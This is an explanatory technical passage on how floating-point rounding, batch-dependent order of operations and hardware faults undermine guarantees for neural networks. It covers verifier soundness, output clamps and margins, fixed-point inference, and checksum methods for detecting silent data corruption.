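Programs split long sums among a processor's parallel units, and the split depends on the chip and the software, so the trained weights don't determine the order of addition. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran a small image classifier on one chip with two sets of low-level routines. The 32-bit outputs differed on all 1,000 test pictures and agreed on average in the first 15 of 23 stored digits, although no predicted class changed.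 They also describe an earlier study in which one program, run on 75 Intel-type platforms, produced up to 26 versions of the output.

The result can also depend on other people's requests, because an AI service processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how a graphics card splits its sums. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab showed in 2025 that changes in batch size are the main reason language models answer the same prompt differently even with deliberate randomness switched off. A deployed network may therefore produce many outputs for an input that has only one output in theory.

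### Misclassified after a proof of safety

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate a verifier's guarantee in practice. They trained classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. From each dataset, they chose 32 pictures that the verifier MIPVerify had certified as safe, meaning that no permitted change could alter the prediction. They dimmed each picture until it only just passed verification, then searched for a permitted change that the running network would misclassify.

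They repeated this for five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a standard software library, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these successes, 66 were on CIFAR-10. They succeeded most often against a fast method that makes larger rounding errors, in 32 of 64 attempts.

Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nobody has proved that the difference covers the rounding error, which can be much larger for some networks. CROWN, a verifier that uses looser bounds, approved none of the dimmed MNIST pictures. Its looser bounds prevented false guarantees on that normally trained network, but Jia and Rinard also built a network with weights chosen to make CROWN give one.

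### Theoretical and practical soundness

Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity generalised the problem in 2025. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact output of the theoretical network, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network could produce, including those caused by random variation in the order of operations.

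Many verifiers achieve theoretical soundness with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. They round lower bounds down and upper bounds up (outward rounding), so the interval always contains the exact result. In *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, Szász (2026) uses the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 to show why containing the exact result isn't enough.

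| Order | Ordinary 64-bit result | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

Both intervals contain the exact answer, 2⁵³ + 2. But if the verifier adds the small numbers first and the deployed machine adds them last, the verifier's interval contains only that answer, and the deployed result lies outside it.

The three researchers proved that interval analysis and its variants are not practically sound, and argued that practical soundness takes far more computation. They tested several well-known verifiers on networks that behave normally in one computing environment and differently in another, such as one with a different precision or order of operations. Every verifier was vulnerable. This matters to anyone who obtains a network from someone else, verifies it on one machine and runs it on another. Szász reports that the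 group has since built a verifier that allows for any order of operations and can bound the effect of these hidden behaviours.

Murray's rounding allowance for robustness certificates also holds for any order of additions. When he tested it on three networks with weights altered to magnify rounding, his certifier correctly approved nothing at the usual radii. But the proof assumes that the machine rounds each operation separately in the standard way, and many specialised chips don't.

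Another approach is to verify the program that will actually run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 problems. With the verifiers' default treatment of mathematical functions, ESBMC was the most successful tool that gave no wrong answers. It settled 162 problems and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 right answers but reported 121 violations that didn't exist, and PeSCo declared ten faulty programs safe. *TorchLean* (2026) instead defines a network once, in the proof language Lean, and uses that definition to run and verify the network. This prevents the network from changing as developers convert it between file formats.

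### What survives in a guaranteed layer

Rounding can't break the guarantees of layers that only compare and select numbers. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's hierarchy layer takes a maximum, which is always one of the stored scores. Leino and colleagues' reordering layer rearranges existing scores, so its safety theorem still holds as long as the stored scores are distinct. A grammar mask allows or blocks each token. Rounding in the backbone may still change which permitted answer these layers choose.

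Rounding can make layers that calculate a correction overshoot. In an honestly trained network, the overshoot is usually about the size of the last stored digit, far smaller than the error from stopping an iterative solver early. But the guarantee for the single-limit formula covers every raw output, and the formula's rounding error grows with the size of that output.

Suppose two generators may together supply at most 100 megawatts, and the backbone returns (10⁹, 0). The excess is 999,999,900, but 32-bit floating-point numbers of this size are 64 apart, so the computer stores 999,999,872. Subtracting half of this from each output gives 500,000,064 and −499,999,936, which add up to 128 megawatts. This is 28 megawatts over the limit, even though the formula is correct in exact arithmetic. Clipping the raw outputs to between −1,000 and 1,000 first would keep the overshoot below 0.001 megawatts.

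A backbone built by an attacker can return anything, including different outputs on different machines. An enforcement layer with clipped inputs and a proved rounding margin still keeps the final output within its limits, because its proof doesn't depend on what the backbone returns. The layer doesn't ensure that the output is correct, so the attacker could still choose the worst permitted action.

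Certificates and weight constraints offer less protection because nothing corrects the output after the network runs. Murray's altered networks had valid Lipschitz bounds in theory, but the Dafny certifier still issued false certificates for them.

### Final clamps, checks and margins

For a limit on a single output, the best remedy is a clamp, which replaces any value above the limit by the limit itself. It needs no arithmetic, so it adds no rounding error and works regardless of how the rest of the network ran. Three details can still break it:

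- The computer may round the limit upwards. In the 32-bit format, 0.3 becomes about 0.300000012, so the designer should store the next lower number instead.
- The clamp has to come after every conversion to another number format, since a conversion can round a permitted value up past the limit.
- Overflow can produce "not a number", and every comparison with it is false. The rule "if y > 10, return 10, otherwise return y" lets it through. "If y ≤ 10, return y, otherwise return 10" doesn't.

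Limits on sums are harder to check. Suppose three outputs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 may total at most 0.6. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding from the left gives 0.6000000000000001, which fails the check, while adding from the right gives 0.6, which passes. The stored versions of the three numbers add up to slightly more than the stored limit, so the output should fail. Rounding every addition upwards solves this. The computed total is then never too low, so any output that passes meets the limit in exact arithmetic. However, the check may reject a few valid outputs.

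Allowing for rounding lowers certified accuracy much more when a verifier has to do it throughout a network. GPUPoly, a version of the DeepPoly certifier for graphics cards, accounts for rounding at each step. Murray found that it certified and correctly classified 49.43 per cent of Fashion MNIST pictures when both the analysis and the network used 64-bit arithmetic, but only 0.02 per cent when both used 32-bit. His own certifier, which adds one allowance at the end, fell from 79.54 to 79.08 per cent with 32-bit networks. Neither certified any pictures in 16-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are thousands of times larger.

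A designer can also tighten the limit by a margin, provided that someone has proved how large the error can be. If u is the largest relative error of one operation (2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic), adding K numbers from first to last gives an error of at most

(K − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |x_K|).

*DTX* (2026), a design for an AI chip, notes that adding K numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, reduces the factor K − 1 in the rounding error bound to log₂K, rounded up. For 1,000 outputs whose absolute values total 100 megawatts, this lowers the bound from about 0.006 megawatts to about 0.00006. The larger bound holds for any order of additions, so a margin of 0.006 megawatts is safe even when the order is unknown.

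Adding a safety margin does not protect an equality constraint from rounding error. If the outputs must total exactly 10, an error in either direction violates the constraint, so a floating-point layer can generally guarantee only that the total is within some tolerance of 10.

### Fixing the order of operations

If the software always adds in the same order, the same input always gives the same output. This is enough to preserve some guarantees. For example, a network with non-negative weights and ReLU activations is monotonic in exact arithmetic. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so with a fixed order of operations, the rounded network is still exactly monotonic.

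A rounded sum may not be monotonic if the order of addition changes. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.9 and 0.9 first and then 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ + 2. If both small inputs rise to 1 and the machine starts with 2⁵³ instead, the result is 2⁵³, so the output falls by 2 although no input fell.

For language models, much of the recent work concerns the slowdown from using a fixed order. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant routines, which give the same result whatever the batch size, and got identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* puts the overhead at about 61.5 per cent, which the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced to about 34 per cent. *CoRun* (2026) found that the overhead for matrix multiplication alone could reach a factor of 36.2. In tests reported in *LLM-42* (2026), adding a single request that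 needed a reproducible answer forced the whole batch onto the slower routines and cut its throughput by 56 per cent.

Several methods reduce this overhead. LLM-42 generates text with the fast routines, checks it with a fixed-order calculation, and rolls back when the results differ. CoRun pads each batch with dummy entries to keep its shape fixed, because most ordinary routines give a request the same result at any position in a batch of the same shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape, at 256 places when generating text, which wastes computation when few people are using the service. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead of its batch-invariant text generation as negligible, so the large early figures probably reflect immature software more than a basic limit.

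*Vosti* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions about the low-level routines, that neither batching nor reusing stored calculations changes a request's result. A reproducible result can still be inaccurate, because adding numbers in a fixed order can give the same wrong total every time. A verifier that assumes a different order can also be wrong about the result.

### Whole-number arithmetic

Fixed-point arithmetic stores each value as a whole number of fixed units, such as thousandths of a millilitre. Adding whole numbers is exact in any order, as long as the total fits in the space provided. A layer using this arithmetic can also make its outputs add up exactly to a required total by setting the last output to whatever remains.

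Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra applied this to networks whose weights and intermediate values are 8-bit whole numbers. With weights from −127 to 127 and values from −128 to 127, no product exceeds 16,256 in size. A 32-bit total can therefore hold 131,072 products without overflowing, and the widest layer they tested had 2,048 channels. They ran two standard image classifiers on two kinds of ARM chip that use different instructions for these sums. Both chips produced identical outputs for all 500 photographs per classifier, and identical intermediate values for the 50 they examined more closely.

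The result doesn't hold on every chip. One instruction on Intel-type processors adds products in pairs and replaces any pair's sum above 32,767 with 32,767. Suppose the products are 18,000, 18,900, −10,000 and −10,000. Pairing the two positive products gives 32,767 instead of 36,900, so the final total is 12,767. Pairing each positive product with a negative one gives the correct total, 16,900. Newer Intel instructions avoid this limit.

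Converting a trained network to 8 bits also produces a different network, so a proof about the 32-bit version doesn't carry over. The two classifiers changed their predictions on 8.0 and 6.8 per cent of the photographs after conversion. Rounding can break weight constraints too. If the converted weights are multiples of 1/127, rounding moves each entry by up to 1/254, which could in principle raise the norm of a 512 × 512 orthogonal matrix from 1 to about 3. The designer has to recompute the Lipschitz bound from the rounded weights.

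Verifying the converted network directly is no easier in general. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that finding a counterexample is still NP-complete when the precision is fixed. It can become harder if the precision is given as part of the problem and the specification refers to individual bits.

Jia and Rinard suggest keeping fast floating-point hardware but choosing weights and values so that every exact result is a multiple of a fixed step. If the step is 0.01 and the error is known to stay below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result, whatever the order of operations.

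For controllers, *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025) proves that a vehicle or aircraft stays safe indefinitely even if each command is off by up to a stated amount, then chooses a fixed-point format whose error stays within that amount, so exact agreement is unnecessary. The margin that protected the cart from an unmodelled slope would protect against rounding error in the same way.

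## Layers that check their own arithmetic for hardware faults

Every guarantee so far depends on the chip carrying out each operation correctly, apart from ordinary rounding, so a hardware fault can break any of them. For example, a clamp may correctly cut an infusion pump's flow rate to 10 millilitres an hour, but a fault that then flips one bit of the stored 32-bit number can change the rate to 20. Some layers therefore check their own arithmetic with a checksum, a total that the program computes in two different ways and compares.

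### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without signaling an error. Error-correcting codes can repair flipped bits in memory, but they don't cover mistakes made during a calculation. The cause is often a defect that shows up only with certain data, temperatures or voltages, so a chip can pass its early tests and start failing months later.

Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, far above the one per million it gives for random bit flips, but doesn't state a time period. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent corruption, and that Google estimated it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training. The six interruptions were 1.4 per cent of the Llama run's unexpected interruptions,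 according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), and include only corruption that engineers noticed and traced.

Ma and colleagues also trained language models on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. The gradient errors never exceeded 5.1 per cent of the correct gradient. The training loss looked almost the same as on a healthy machine, although the weights slowly drifted away from the healthy machine's weights. Most models fine-tuned on the faulty machines worked normally, but on one machine, two of the six fine-tuning runs produced models that got every test question wrong.

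### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Huang and Abraham introduced checksums for matrix operations in 1984. Suppose a layer multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the input (5, 6). The outputs are 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39. The program also adds up the matrix's columns, which gives (4, 6), and multiplies these sums by the same input:

4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56 = 17 + 39.

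If a flipped bit turns 39 into 55, the outputs add up to 72 instead of 56, and the check fails.

The two totals agree for any matrix W and input x, because adding up the entries of Wx is the same as multiplying x by W's column sums. Training therefore can't invalidate the check. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the check takes less than 0.1 per cent as many operations as the multiplication. But it also has to read more data from memory, and memory reads often limit the speed of a language model in use. For this reason, *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) protects only selected layers.

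Errors that cancel can pass the check. If the bit worth 16 flips in both outputs, 17 becomes 1 and 39 becomes 55, and the total is still 56. A second checksum, which multiplies each row by its position before summing, detects these errors. The weighted column sums are 1 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 4) = (7, 10), which give 7 × 5 + 10 × 6 = 95. The correct outputs also give 17 + 2 × 39 = 95, but the corrupted ones give 1 + 2 × 55 = 111.

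The second checksum can also locate a single error. If 39 changes to 55 and the other outputs are correct, the plain total is 16 too high and the weighted total is 32 too high. Dividing 32 by 16 gives 2, so the error is in the second output, and subtracting 16 restores 39.

This repair can make the result worse if more than one output is wrong. Suppose a layer has three outputs, and the first and third are each 8 too high. The plain total is again 16 too high and the weighted total 32 too high, so the program subtracts 16 from the second output, which was right. All three outputs are now wrong, and both checks pass. Recomputing the result avoids this, but if the chip has a permanent defect, the program may have to do so on a different chip.

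In exact arithmetic, and with at most one error, a passed check guarantees that the layer computed Wx correctly, but not that W and x were right. If a fault corrupted the input before either calculation began, both totals contain the same mistake and agree. They also agree if training produced bad weights, so a network can pass every check and still output a dangerous flow rate. Preventing that requires an output specification and a layer that enforces it.

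### Choosing a tolerance

In whole-number arithmetic, any difference between the totals indicates a fault. In floating-point arithmetic, the two calculations round differently, so the program has to allow a difference up to some tolerance t. If rounding alone can never separate the totals by more than t, the check raises no false alarms and detects any error larger than 2t that occurs alone. A higher tolerance makes false alarms less likely but leaves larger errors undetected. For an output limit to hold despite undetected errors, the designer has to include both those errors and rounding in the safety margin.

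The classical tolerance comes from a bound on rounding error in long sums. The bound applies only if the number of terms times the relative rounding error is at most 0.01. For 4,096 terms, Ma and colleagues calculate that this product is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but 32 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI that keeps only eight binary digits. When they tried the check in bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy machines.

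Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, set the tolerance by measurement instead. Khosla ran 20,000 fault-free bfloat16 multiplications on one type of graphics card, recorded about 80 million differences between checksums, and extrapolated from these to a tolerance that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. The table shows how often the check then detected bits that Khosla flipped in the output. The exponent sets a number's scale, and the mantissa holds its digits.

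| Part of the number | One flip detected | Four flips detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 78% | 100% |
| Exponent, upper four bits | 83% | 100% |
| Exponent, lower four bits | 69% | 98% |
| Mantissa, upper four bits | 5% | 12% |
| Mantissa, lower three bits | 0% | 0% |

Before collecting any data, Khosla set a target of detecting 90 per cent of single exponent flips. The result was 76 per cent. Flips in the lowest three bits changed a value by about 0.4 to 3 per cent, which is too little to distinguish from rounding in the rest of the row.

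Even a rate of one false alarm per million multiplications can produce many false alarms in a large training run. If 16,000 chips each perform 1,000 multiplications per training step, there will be about 16 false alarms per step. This is tolerable if each alarm only causes one multiplication to be repeated, but not if each alarm stops the run.

Khosla's first analysis also missed some of the largest errors. When a flipped exponent bit made the difference between the totals infinite or "not a number", the comparison with the tolerance came out false. This lowered the measured detection rate by up to 14 percentage points in some tests. As with a final clamp, the program must explicitly treat such values as failures.

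A tolerance measured on one set of matrices may be wrong for another. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates the tolerance for each multiplication from the mean, maximum and minimum of the matrices' rows. It raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting. In bfloat16, it detected every flip in the top four exponent bits but at most 20 per cent of flips in the lowest exponent bit. The tolerance is still loose, at 48 times the actual rounding difference for 128 × 128 matrices and 158 times for 2,048 × 2,048. On an Ascend AI chip, the whole system added 12 per cent to the running time on average.

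Many chips add up 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic and round only the final result. Gao and colleagues found that comparing the totals before this rounding allows a tolerance about 1,000 times smaller, which makes the test much more sensitive. However, the test would then miss a fault during the rounding itself.

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) found that faults in the lowest bits are almost harmless when a trained model is answering questions, so missing them may not matter much. Small errors are riskier during training, because the size of an error doesn't determine how much harm it does. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and cause lasting damage.

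### Convolutions and attention

The same check works for convolutions, because they are also linear. Suppose two kernels, (1, 2) and (3, 4), slide along the input (5, 6, 7). The first gives 17 and 20, and the second gives 39 and 46. The summed kernel, (4, 6), gives 56 and 66, which equal 17 + 39 and 20 + 46. FT-CNN, a 2021 design cited by Gao and colleagues, protects convolutional networks with checksums.

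The check doesn't work across nonlinear steps. For example, −3 and 5 add up to 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged, but applying ReLU to each number first gives 0 and 5, which add up to 5. The total before the step therefore doesn't determine the total after it. A program has to finish one check before each nonlinear step, start another after it, and protect the step itself in some other way.

An attention layer multiplies its input by three weight matrices to produce queries, keys and values, then multiplies the queries by the keys to get scores. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The layer multiplies these weights by the values, and multiplies the result by a final weight matrix. *ATTNChecker* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2024) groups these six multiplications into three sections, the first of which ends just before softmax. It carries checksums through each section and compares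 them only at the section's end, so it needs fewer checks than it would if it checked every multiplication.

ATTNChecker targets infinite, "not a number" and extremely large values, which can ruin a training run. When Liang and colleagues put a single "not a number" into an unprotected model, training failed in 55 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the location. The usual repair also fails on such values. If 39 becomes infinity in the earlier example, both totals are infinite and their ratio is meaningless. ATTNChecker instead searches for the extreme value and rebuilds it from the others (56 − 17 = 39).

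Liang and colleagues tested ATTNChecker on four language models, including BERT and GPT-2. They inserted one extreme error per run, covering about 5,000 positions in each matrix, and ATTNChecker detected and corrected every error. It added about 11 per cent to the time for attention and 7 per cent to the time for each training step.

An error inside softmax would go undetected, because the program computes the next checksums from softmax's output. *FT-Transformer* (2025) protects softmax separately by restricting its values to a permitted range, but this can't detect a wrong value within the range. Computing softmax twice would catch more errors and add little arithmetic, since matrix multiplications make up more than 99 per cent of the work in attention. In *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025) propose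 hardware that covers the query, key and value calculation, including softmax, with a single check. It increases the chip area of an attention accelerator by 5.3 per cent and its energy use by less than 1.9 per cent.

### Simulated faults and real ones

All these detection rates come from errors that researchers inserted, so they depend on how closely those errors resemble real ones. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in the logic gates of a data-centre graphics chip, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Of about 600 million corrupted values, 51 per cent had become zero, 48 per cent were other wrong but ordinary-looking numbers, and only 1 per cent were infinite or "not a number". ATTNChecker's perfect score therefore applies mostly to a rare but harmful kind of corruption.

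Fewer than 40 per cent of the bit-flip errors involved a single bit, and exponent bits were the least likely to flip. Tests that flip one exponent bit at a time may therefore overstate how well a checksum detects faults. Faults in the chip's control logic often set a large part of a processing unit's output to zero. If such a fault also sets both checksum totals to zero, they agree and the check passes. Computing the totals on separate hardware would make this less likely.

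Ma and colleagues' test on the 15 faulty machines is the best evidence on real faults, and it is discouraging. They added checksums to every linear layer and trained in 32-bit arithmetic, where the classical tolerance is valid. The check raised frequent alarms on only one machine and few or none on the other 14. They suggest that many errors were too small to exceed the tolerance, or that the faults occurred outside the matrix multiplications. The checks also slowed the machines, which may have made faults rarer. Because they had measured the corruption in separate bfloat16 runs, the test doesn't show what fraction of the errors the check missed.

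They conclude that repeating calculations may be the best way to detect this corruption reliably. Repeating every calculation would at least double the work, so they propose a spare group of chips that repeats the work of one other group at each training step and compares the gradients. An exact comparison requires both groups to add numbers in the same order, and a fault can go unnoticed until the spare group checks the affected chips.
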